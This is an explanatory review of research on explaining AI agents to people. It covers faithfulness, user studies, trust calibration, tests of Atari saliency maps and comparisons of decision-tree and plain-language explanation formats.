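# Validating explanations and modelling users in explainable human-agent interaction

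## What it means to explain an agent, and how explanations are tested

Explainable human-agent interaction is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies systems that work alongside people and must explain what they do. It draws on machine learning, robotics and the psychology of explanation. Its roots go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, which could display the chain of rules behind a diagnosis. Systems that learn their behaviour from data have no such chain to display, and much of the field's recent work is on developing a substitute.

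In a simple case, a greenhouse robot patrols the aisles, reads soil sensors, photographs leaves and recommends to the grower which beds to water. Its advice is good most mornings, but the grower has to notice when it is wrong, with only a few seconds for each bed. The robot's software retrains overnight on the grower's corrections, so by Friday it behaves slightly differently from how it did on Monday.

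When the grower asks why bed 12 is on today's list, the explanation the robot displays raises three questions that researchers have not settled. The first is whether the explanation is accurate and helps the grower act better. The second is whether it gives this particular grower information she lacks and can use. The third is whether an explanation given on Monday will still hold on Friday.

### Agents, policies and mental models

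An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time to pursue a goal. Its policy is the rule, often learned, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its reward function is the set of scores that defines its goal. For example, the greenhouse robot might gain points for getting a dry bed watered and lose some for distance travelled.

Explaining an agent is harder than explaining a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input. A classifier that labels a photograph of a leaf "diseased" makes one decision from one image, and an explanation can point to the spots on the leaf. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods built for classifiers do not transfer directly to agents, because an agent acts in sequence and has goals and plans, so that the cause of a decision can lie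 in the past or the future. The standard mathematics makes the point clear. An agent that learns by trial and error tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose watering a dry bed earns 5 points, γ is 0.9, and the battery has enough charge for one more job. Watering bed 12 now earns 5 points and then nothing. Driving to the charger earns nothing at first but lets the robot water two beds afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.55. A robot with a good policy leaves bed 12 dry because of the rewards it can earn later, not because of anything about bed 12.

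In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well an older method, feature attribution, works for agents. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. On a conventional classification task, it produced stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two benchmarks for agents built on language models, it showed which kinds of fault were associated with failure across many runs but could not reliably identify the fault in a particular run, which a person needs to know to understand why that run failed. A language model that checked each run's log against a list of possible faults did better. It found that losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the attributions ranked general traits such as error recovery, while the language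 model had the whole log.

Such an account can be long. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that returns from an exploration task and answers a supervisor's questions. It has to report the alternatives it considered, what it did and why, where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. Some agents store explicit beliefs and goals, so their software can search a log and cite either one. It might say that the bed is on the list because the soil is dry (a belief) or because the tomatoes must be ready by the weekend (a goal). Not every entry in the log is worth citing, as Sado and colleagues point out, and the right choice depends on the listener.

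A mental model is what a person believes about how the agent works and what it will do. A user model is the system's estimate of a person's knowledge, beliefs or needs. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, trace user models to tutoring software, which estimated what a pupil had understood in order to choose suitable material. If the grower thinks "it fusses over the tomatoes", she already has a mental model of the robot. The robot has a user model only if its designers gave it one, for example a record that this grower has raised tomatoes for twenty years and doesn't need dry soil explained to her.

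### Explanation, faithfulness and justification

Authors in this field use "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" almost interchangeably. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) try to distinguish them. They call the agent's learned decision procedure L. An interpretation, I, is a representation of L's logic, such as a diagram, a list of important inputs or a sentence. The explanation, E, is the understanding a person gains from I. Most other researchers use "explanation" for the message itself, but the narrower usage is helpful because two people can understand the same message differently, so nobody can tell from the message alone whether it explained anything. Oddly, Rosenfeld and Richardson's own formula, E = I(L(R × F, T)), has terms for the training records (R), features (F) and targets (T) but none for the person.

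In their scheme, faithfulness is the degree to which an interpretation's logic resembles the agent's. Explicitness is how immediately the intended user can understand the interpretation. They reserve "transparent" for interpretations that are both faithful and explicit. A justification is a reason why the user should accept the decision, and it need not be connected to how the agent reached that decision.

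A justification can be persuasive but unfaithful. Suppose the greenhouse robot's penalty for travel is too large, so its learned policy favours beds near the water tap. When the grower asks about bed 12, the robot shows a photograph of a drooping leaf with the words "this plant is short of water". The message is clear, the leaf is drooping, and bed 12 may well need water, but the policy would have picked bed 12 even if the leaves had been upright, because it is near the tap. The grower could discover this by moving the tap and seeing the robot's list change while the leaves stayed the same.

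Usefulness, meaning how much an explanation improves what a person can predict, decide or do, is another separate property. If the beds by the tap also get the most sun in August, drooping leaves will track the robot's choices fairly well, and a grower who believes the message can predict those choices until the pattern changes in October. A complete printout of the robot's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would not help the grower. Rosenfeld and Richardson give a less extreme example: a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is about as understandable as a learned model gets, but one with thousands of rules is too large for anyone to take in. The reasoning traces that language models write before answering may also be persuasive but misleading, as Chaduvula and colleagues note.

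Rosenfeld and Richardson organise the design of explanations around the questions why, who, what, when and how. The "why" question is whether an explanation is unhelpful, beneficial or critical for the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more specifically that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol levels and ignores whether patients will keep taking the pills. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify. The greenhouse robot's travel penalty is a small example of incompleteness, because it was an inaccurate proxy for what the grower wanted.

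"Who" separates ordinary users, experts and outside parties such as regulators. "What" is the type of interpretation, such as a model that people can read directly, an analysis of important inputs, or similar past cases offered as examples. "When" is whether the explanation comes before, during or after the task. The grower can veto a watering only if the reason arrives beforehand, but an engineer looking for a fault can wait until evening.

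"How" concerns evaluation, and here the proposal is weaker. Rosenfeld and Richardson would grade the agent's performance, the interpretation and the user's response, then multiply the grades together, each with a weight for its importance. One advantage of multiplying is that a zero for faithfulness makes the whole score zero. But if the weights are plain factors in the product, they cancel out when two systems are compared, so weighting faithfulness twice as heavily as speed would not change any ranking. Using the weights as exponents would fix that. A deeper problem is that they describe the user's score as acceptance of the interpretation, and the drooping leaf explanation would score very well on that measure.

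### Testing with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, and most later work has kept this division. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, growers would run greenhouses with and without the robot's explanations, and researchers would compare crops, water bills or errors caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite a homework-hint system whose developers judged it by whether students then did better on a test. They recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help with the same task.

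Human-grounded evaluation still involves people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might look at pictures of beds and say which one the robot will choose, or pick the better of two explanations. This is cheaper and easier to control, but the simplified task may leave out what made the real one hard. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a decision tree or how closely a simplified model reproduces the original's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once studies with people have shown that the proxy tracks what people understand. Computed measures are also useful for checking whether an explanation matches the agent's inner workings, because this is a fact about the agent that cannot be established by asking users.

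In practice, researchers often don't test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned some form of human testing in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. The figure is probably too low, because the search would miss papers that ran a user study but didn't mention it in the abstract. In an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, one in five reported such a study. Another survey covered 25 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, and found that 17 had no user testing. Even by these higher estimates, most methods are not tested with people, and some of the tests are poor. Suh and colleagues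 found evaluations that consisted of asking participants, yes or no, whether they thought the system was explainable.

### Satisfaction, prediction and performance

In studies with human participants, the easiest thing to measure is whether they liked the explanation. The best-known instrument for this is Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users who have worked with the system rate their agreement with statements such as that the explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" or "is useful to my goals". Hoffman and colleagues pair the scale with a similar checklist for independent researchers, who judge the explanation on paper.

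To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 attendees at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements were essential, and found that answers to the items were consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that fell just short of conventional statistical significance with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements, so the exercise supports the claim that people notice a shoddy explanation. It gives little reason to think they would notice a polished but false one. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the later journal version, concedes that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal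 or flawed.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested that possibility directly. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits, and the software revealed the correct answer after each practice problem. One group of 63 also received explanations with real information about the underlying rules. A second received "placebic" explanations, which sound explanatory but add nothing new, and a third received none. All then solved ten new problems without help. Those who had read the real explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read the placebic ones. The effect was modest, with group membership accounting for about 6% of the variation in error. Compared with no explanation, the advantage of real explanations was not significant for error (p = 0.07), but it was significant for bonus payments, which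 rewarded accuracy. Participants rated the real and placebic explanations as equally satisfying, so satisfaction ratings failed to distinguish informative explanations from empty ones.

A prediction test asks people to say what the system will do in a new situation, so it measures their mental model more directly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) first showed students 16 examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs and had them predict its output on new cases. The students then saw the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predicted again. The difference in accuracy between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations. The test cases excluded the explained examples, because the explanations could have given away the answers. Students also had to answer every item, so explanations that covered only a few easy cases gained no advantage.

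Hase and Bansal also balanced their test cases between ones the classifier got right and ones it got wrong, a precaution that matters a great deal for agents. If the greenhouse robot is right nine times in ten, a grower who correctly judges for herself which beds are dry will predict its decisions 90% of the time without knowing anything about it. We can tell whether she understands the robot, and not just the crop, only from the cases where the robot is wrong.

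With these controls in place, most explanations did little. Of five methods, one raised students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on data about people's incomes, and another raised it by 9.5 points when students had to predict how an edit to the input would change the output. These were the only clear gains in about twenty comparisons, where chance alone would be expected to produce about one, and only a handful of students tested each method. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped. A composite of several methods was rated among the best but brought no clear improvement.

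Prediction tests have limits too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes them as a move away from internal faithfulness towards usefulness. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as in the August greenhouse, because a false account that happens to correlate with the truth will pass a prediction test. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good task performance, the third kind of measure, which counts what the person and the agent achieve together. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on simulated industrial plants in which operators performed well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of the process, and they advise using more than one way of probing mental models. In the greenhouse, the choice of measure depends on what the grower has to do. Task performance is what counts if she only has to get the watering right, but if she must also step in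 when something new happens, her performance on ordinary days is weak evidence that she can.

### Trust calibration

Much of the grower's performance depends on when she follows the robot. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on an agent matches its reliability in each case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

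A simple count shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the robot makes 20 recommendations, each either "water this bed" or "leave it", and 10 are right and 10 wrong. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right outcome. Four growers respond as follows.

| Grower | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement with robot | Correct decisions | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
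|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Carla | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Dev | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Ana and Ben agree with the robot equally often, and a questionnaire about their overall trust might well give them the same middling score. But Ana can tell good advice from bad, while Ben does no better than chance. Accuracy alone is not enough either, because Ben, Carla and Dev all get half their decisions right for entirely different reasons. An explanation that made Carla more sceptical would help her but would be useless to Dev. Identifying what each person needs therefore requires the two separate rates.

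The even split of right and wrong advice is artificial but useful, because high accuracy could otherwise hide over-reliance. If the robot were right 95 times in 100, Carla would be 95% accurate by accepting all its advice. That would look like excellent judgement, but her rate of over-reliance would still be 100%.

When Ana accepts a correct recommendation, she may have learned something from the robot or may already have thought the same. Many researchers therefore have participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use this method. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet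 Biased AI* (2025) explains that a perfect user scores 1 on both. Suppose Ana had already reached the right answer in 8 of the 10 cases of good advice, and switched in one of the other two. Her relative AI reliance is 1/2, much lower than her acceptance rate of 9/10. If she began with the right answer in all 10 cases of bad advice and kept it in 9, her relative self-reliance is 9/10. The method requires people to decide before they see any advice, which few workplaces do and which may itself make people more careful.

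Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so a fair number could have missed growers like Dev. Explanations that listed important features or showed similar examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, whereas interventions that made people think harder about the advice tended to improve it. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to someone who has grown tomatoes for twenty years.

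*Measures for explainable AI* also criticises the metaphor of calibration itself for assuming that trust is a single state which settles towards one ideal value, when people reasonably trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others. Counting case by case partly answers this objection, since one can count seedlings and mature plants separately. But it does not deal with change over time, which Raees and Papangelis say few of the experiments followed. Suppose the robot used to be wrong about seedlings, and the grower learned to ignore it there. After a policy update, a change in its policy through further learning, the robot gets seedlings right. If she still ignores it there, what used to be good judgement is now under-reliance.

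## Saliency maps for Atari agents: is the explanation true of the agent?

The greenhouse grower could check the drooping-leaf explanation by moving the tap. Much of the early research on this kind of test used agents that play old Atari video games, which researchers can replay exactly and alter. It examined explanations called saliency maps, pictures that colour the parts of the screen an agent's decision seems to depend on.

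### How a perturbation map is made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a way of making these maps that later researchers tested repeatedly. Their agents were neural networks with two outputs. One, the actor, gives each possible joystick move a score, and the network converts the scores into probabilities. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. The map for a single frame of the game takes four steps:

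1. The software picks a point on the screen and blurs a small patch around it, fading smoothly into the untouched image.
2. It feeds the altered frame to the network and records the actor's new scores.
3. It measures how far the scores have moved, using S = ½[(z₁ − z′₁)² + (z₂ − z′₂)² + …], where z₁ is the first move's score before the blur and z′₁ is its score afterwards.
4. It repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, then adds the results to the picture in blue, with the brightest colour where S is largest.

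A second map, in red, does the same for the critic's estimate. Greydanus and colleagues blurred part of the image instead of covering it with a grey square because a square adds new edges that the network may respond to. Blurring the ball in Pong, a simple table-tennis game, only makes its position less certain.

The formula can give a higher saliency to a region that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour than to one that does. Suppose a Pong agent scores "up" at 2, "stay" at 0.5 and "down" at −1, which gives "up" a probability of 79%. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1.5 and −1, so the agent now prefers to stay, and S is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Blurring a piece of the border raises all three scores by 1, so S is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 and the border gets the brighter colour. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so blurring the border doesn't change the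 agent's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

### From maps to stories

The maps suggested how the agents played. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. To a viewer, it seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim high. But as the ball approached, the map showed almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, strong agents dig a tunnel so that the ball gets trapped above the wall and scores quickly. The critic's map lit up at one end of the wall within 20 frames and stayed lit for another 70. Greydanus and colleagues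 described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their maps in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player and encoded the expert's likeliest move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. A control group of agents got random hints. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps picked out the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them. So the method can find a feature that matters. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this planted feature was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, so their explanations of the Pong and Breakout agents had no such support.

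Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading Breakout agent and a control agent. The share who correctly judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The maps were also known to be informative in this case, so the survey doesn't show how people cope with misleading ones.

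### Changing the game instead of the picture

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test. One claim was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that false.

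Atrey and colleagues proposed that each claim should name what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that results. In the tunnel example, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly built tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This version can be shown to be false, because if the agent recognises tunnels, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it.

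To try this, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Moving the bricks inside the game produces a frame the real game could draw, whereas blurring a patch produces one it never would, and a network's response to such a picture may mean little. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. Besides perturbation maps, they made object maps, which show the effect of hiding whole objects, and Jacobian maps, which show how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel.

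The tunnel claim failed because saliency on the tunnel depended on the tunnel's position, not just on its presence. Shifting the bricks left weakened the saliency, and shifting them right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

The second claim was that the agent might use Amidar's displayed score to track its progress along its route, since the score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each intervention. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. Across the four interventions, the correlation between the change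 in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. They describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but their table lists very small p-values for three of the four. The correlations are weak either way, since even 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

The evidence partly supported the claim about the score. Tampering with the score harmed the agent, which suggests that its decisions depended on the score, as the map implied. But the map did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most damage.

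The third claim was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, because close enemies looked brighter on the saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues compared 1,000 frames of ordinary play with frames in which they had moved the enemies. They conclude that saliency had no substantial relationship with distance, but this leaves out some of what their figures for perturbation maps show. In those figures, a negative number means that closer enemies were brighter.

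| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In ordinary play all five correlations were statistically significant, so the visual impression had some basis. When the researchers set the distances themselves, only the first enemy's correlation remained significant, and it was small. Something other than distance probably produced the original pattern. For example, enemies might come close mainly in parts of the maze where the agent has to make a decision anyway.

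These tests covered only two games and one training algorithm. For the claims about the tunnel and the enemies, Atrey and colleagues measured whether saliency changed as the claims implied, not whether the agent aimed at the tunnel or dodged the enemies. An agent could avoid nearby enemies well even if its saliency map doesn't vary with their distance. The experiments refute the inference from the map to the behaviour, which could fail because the map is a poor record of the network or because people read too much into it.

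### Randomisation checks

Researchers can test, without interpreting the picture, whether a map reflects the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two such tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and retrained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

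Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive influences backwards through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted might easily believe the network had recognised the bird. Plain gradients, the basis of Jacobian maps, passed the test.

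If a map fails the check, it would look much the same had the network learned something else, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to find faults in the network. Passing the check shows much less, because a program could pass easily without explaining anything, by colouring pixels at random with the network's weights as the seed.

Later researchers found that failing a sanity check can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Its example is Integrated Gradients, which fails if researchers discard the plus and minus signs in its maps and passes if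 they keep them.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight test to the Greydanus method, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. Randomising the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice, changed the maps surprisingly little. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. When they changed the formula to measure only the agent's chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer. This fits the weakness in the Pong example, where a change shared by all the actions scored highly without affecting the decision.

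The researchers also ran an insertion test. They obscured the whole screen, then uncovered the pixels a few at a time, starting with the brightest on the saliency map. If the map is faithful, the agent's original output should return quickly. None of the five methods they compared was consistently best. Some were better at finding what made the agent rate its situation highly, and others at finding what made it prefer one action. The ranking also depended on whether the researchers obscured the screen with black or with random noise.

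### A correct map and the wrong story

A saliency map that misrepresents the network has a technical fault, which a better formula may fix. People can also draw conclusions that an accurate map doesn't support. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) give a clear example from Pong in *HackAtari*. The maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents had a sensible grasp of the game. But the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues altered the game's memory so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the altered version reached 18.1, so it was winnable, and a handful of human players did about as badly on both versions.

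The map correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent, which used it to locate the ball. A viewer would naturally assume that the agent was monitoring its opponent. Even a perfectly accurate map would not correct this mistake, because a saliency map shows where the relevant information is, not how the agent uses it.

A claim about how the agent uses information can still be tested by changing what the agent sees. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle, changing the paddle's movement should disrupt the agent's play, and changing something irrelevant should not. The second test is easy to forget, but it matters. Delfosse and colleagues found that painting every car the same colour in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, cut an agent's score from 31.4 to 24.6. Agents this fragile may do worse after almost any change, so a drop in score is weak evidence for a particular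 explanation unless comparable changes elsewhere don't lower the score. The evidence from Pong is fairly strong because the altered frames look ordinary and hiding the opponent also made agents miss the ball.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to 17 games, with changes that mostly made the games easier. Every type of agent they tested lost a significant part of its score overall, although one type still averaged above the human benchmark. In a separate study, 128 people who had practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes maintained their scores on many of the variations. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly.

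Saliency maps can still suggest hypotheses for experiments to test, and Atrey and colleagues recommend them for this exploratory use. One of the few tested claims in their survey came about this way. Annasamy and Sycara guessed from maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent that it was memorising positions. They then placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent ignored it, which supported their guess. Greydanus and colleagues' maps of their own weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed little response to the ghosts, so they checked the reward function and found that it gave no penalty for being caught. Later experiments also partly supported their account of Pong, finding that other agents had an unhealthy dependence on the opponent, although of a different kind.

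### What work since 2024 has found

Researchers have since compared methods more systematically, but their results depend on how they define faithfulness. *XRL-Bench* (2024) scored explanation methods for reinforcement learning on four measures and found that gradient-based methods were significantly more faithful than perturbation-based ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that measures of faithfulness differ in what they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. They can rank the same explanations differently, so a ranking like the one in *XRL-Bench* needs caution. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses maps to measure how an agent's focus shifts during training. It cites earlier work in which agents' maps came to resemble records of where human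 players look, but this resemblance is not evidence that a map is true of the network.

A more direct solution is to test methods on a system whose workings are fully known. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software that supports gradient calculations. On 64 games, its memory and screen exactly matched those of an established emulator, a program that imitates the console. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but a naive gradient calculation found that the joystick had no influence on the screen. This is because the cannon's position changes in whole steps, and gradients can't pass through a step. A modified calculation correctly showed the joystick influencing only the cannon. So far, this work has only tested explanations of the console, and Maier and colleagues have not yet studied a learned agent or ranked methods.

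Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, made intervention part of generating the explanation. In their system, a language model uses saliency-like tools to draft an explanation of an agent's choice, then splits the draft into separate claims. If one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the system removes the iron from the situation and runs the agent's policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

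The researchers tested this on three agents trained with different rewards in Crafter, a game of exploring, gathering and building. For each explanation, the same language model used the text to predict what the agent would do in five altered situations, and the researchers ran the agent to check. With verification, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best rival method and 17% for the same system without verification. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, 18% were correct. The unverified explanations were just as fluent and relevant, so readers could not have told from the writing that they were less accurate.

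The gain is large, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The comparison also somewhat favours the new system, because the system checks its claims by editing situations and the benchmark scores them the same way. Each explanation is tested on different cases, so one that makes simple claims may get an easier test. The advantage disappeared on three standard data sets about people's health, credit and criminal records. A language model that never consulted the system it was explaining scored 0.74, against 0.70 for the verified explanations, probably because it could guess the answers from general knowledge.

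Verification also increases the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used per question from 14,900 to about 38,700. It requires software that can edit the situation and rerun the agent, which is easier to arrange in a game than in a physical setting such as a greenhouse. Kim and colleagues did not ask people to predict the agents' behaviour, so we don't yet know whether the more faithful explanations would also be more useful.

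## Decision trees and plain language: what users prefer and what helps them predict

To find out what makes an explanation useful, researchers can give people the same faithful account of an agent in different formats. Differences in what people understand should then come from the format. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) did this with a simulated self-driving car in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*.

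### One policy in four formats

The car drove on a three-lane highway and followed a decision tree three levels deep, with at most eight possible endings. Tambwekar and Gombolay took the tree from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified for the car, so it was the policy itself rather than a simplified copy of a neural network. Each participant saw the tree in one of four formats, all containing the same information: a tree diagram, a paragraph generated from a template ("basic text"), a version with simpler wording and indentation ("modified text"), or a short program of if-else statements.

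The 231 participants, recruited online, first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy controlled the car in both versions. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. Some options combined several actions, such as moving right and speeding up, and one had the car keep its speed and hit the car in front. Participants also rated their confidence. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation, then completed a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust.

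The main measure combined accuracy with confidence:

score = (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + c₄d₄) after − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + c₄d₄) before

Here d is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Someone who moves from a wrong answer at confidence 0.6 to a right one at 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question. The total can range from −8 to 8.

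People predicted best with the tree. After adjustment for earlier answers, they got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Compared with the modified text, the combined score was 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program.

Participants judged the modified text more useful than either the tree or the program. They rated both texts and the tree easier to use than the program. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found language more usable, but they report no advantage for text over the tree in ease of use. The format did not significantly affect trust.

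The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without an explanation, so its results rank the formats but can't show how much the modified text helped beyond a second look at the clips. The tree was also very small, so its advantage may not carry over to larger ones. To explain a policy stored in a neural network this way, researchers would first have to approximate it with a tree, which could make the explanation less faithful to the policy.

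### Computing experience and the crash

The modified text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with little computing experience than among people with more. The tree's lead over the text was therefore smaller for beginners, though the text did not necessarily overtake it. In usefulness ratings, the text's advantage over the program was also smaller among more experienced participants. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little or no programming experience often found it confusing.

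These results support matching the format to the user, but they are fairly weak evidence for any particular rule. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, about a dozen for each format, and they rated their own experience. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference, so asking users for their learning style would not have helped here.

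Seeing the crash had less effect than the paper's abstract suggests. People who saw the car succeed had a better attitude to the agent than those who saw it crash, on a measure that included whether using it would be pleasant. The video did not significantly change people's ratings of the agent's usefulness or ease of use, or how well they made predictions using its explanation. The video may have affected trust, but the data didn't meet the statistical test's assumptions, and Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion.

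### Eight conditions, one level of accuracy

In an earlier experiment from the same university, reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared more kinds of explanation. They had 286 people answer common-sense questions about short stories, with advice from a virtual agent. One group got no explanations. The other seven got one type each, including decision trees, similar past cases, probability scores and counterfactuals, which describe how the story would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and on those its explanations supported the wrong answer.

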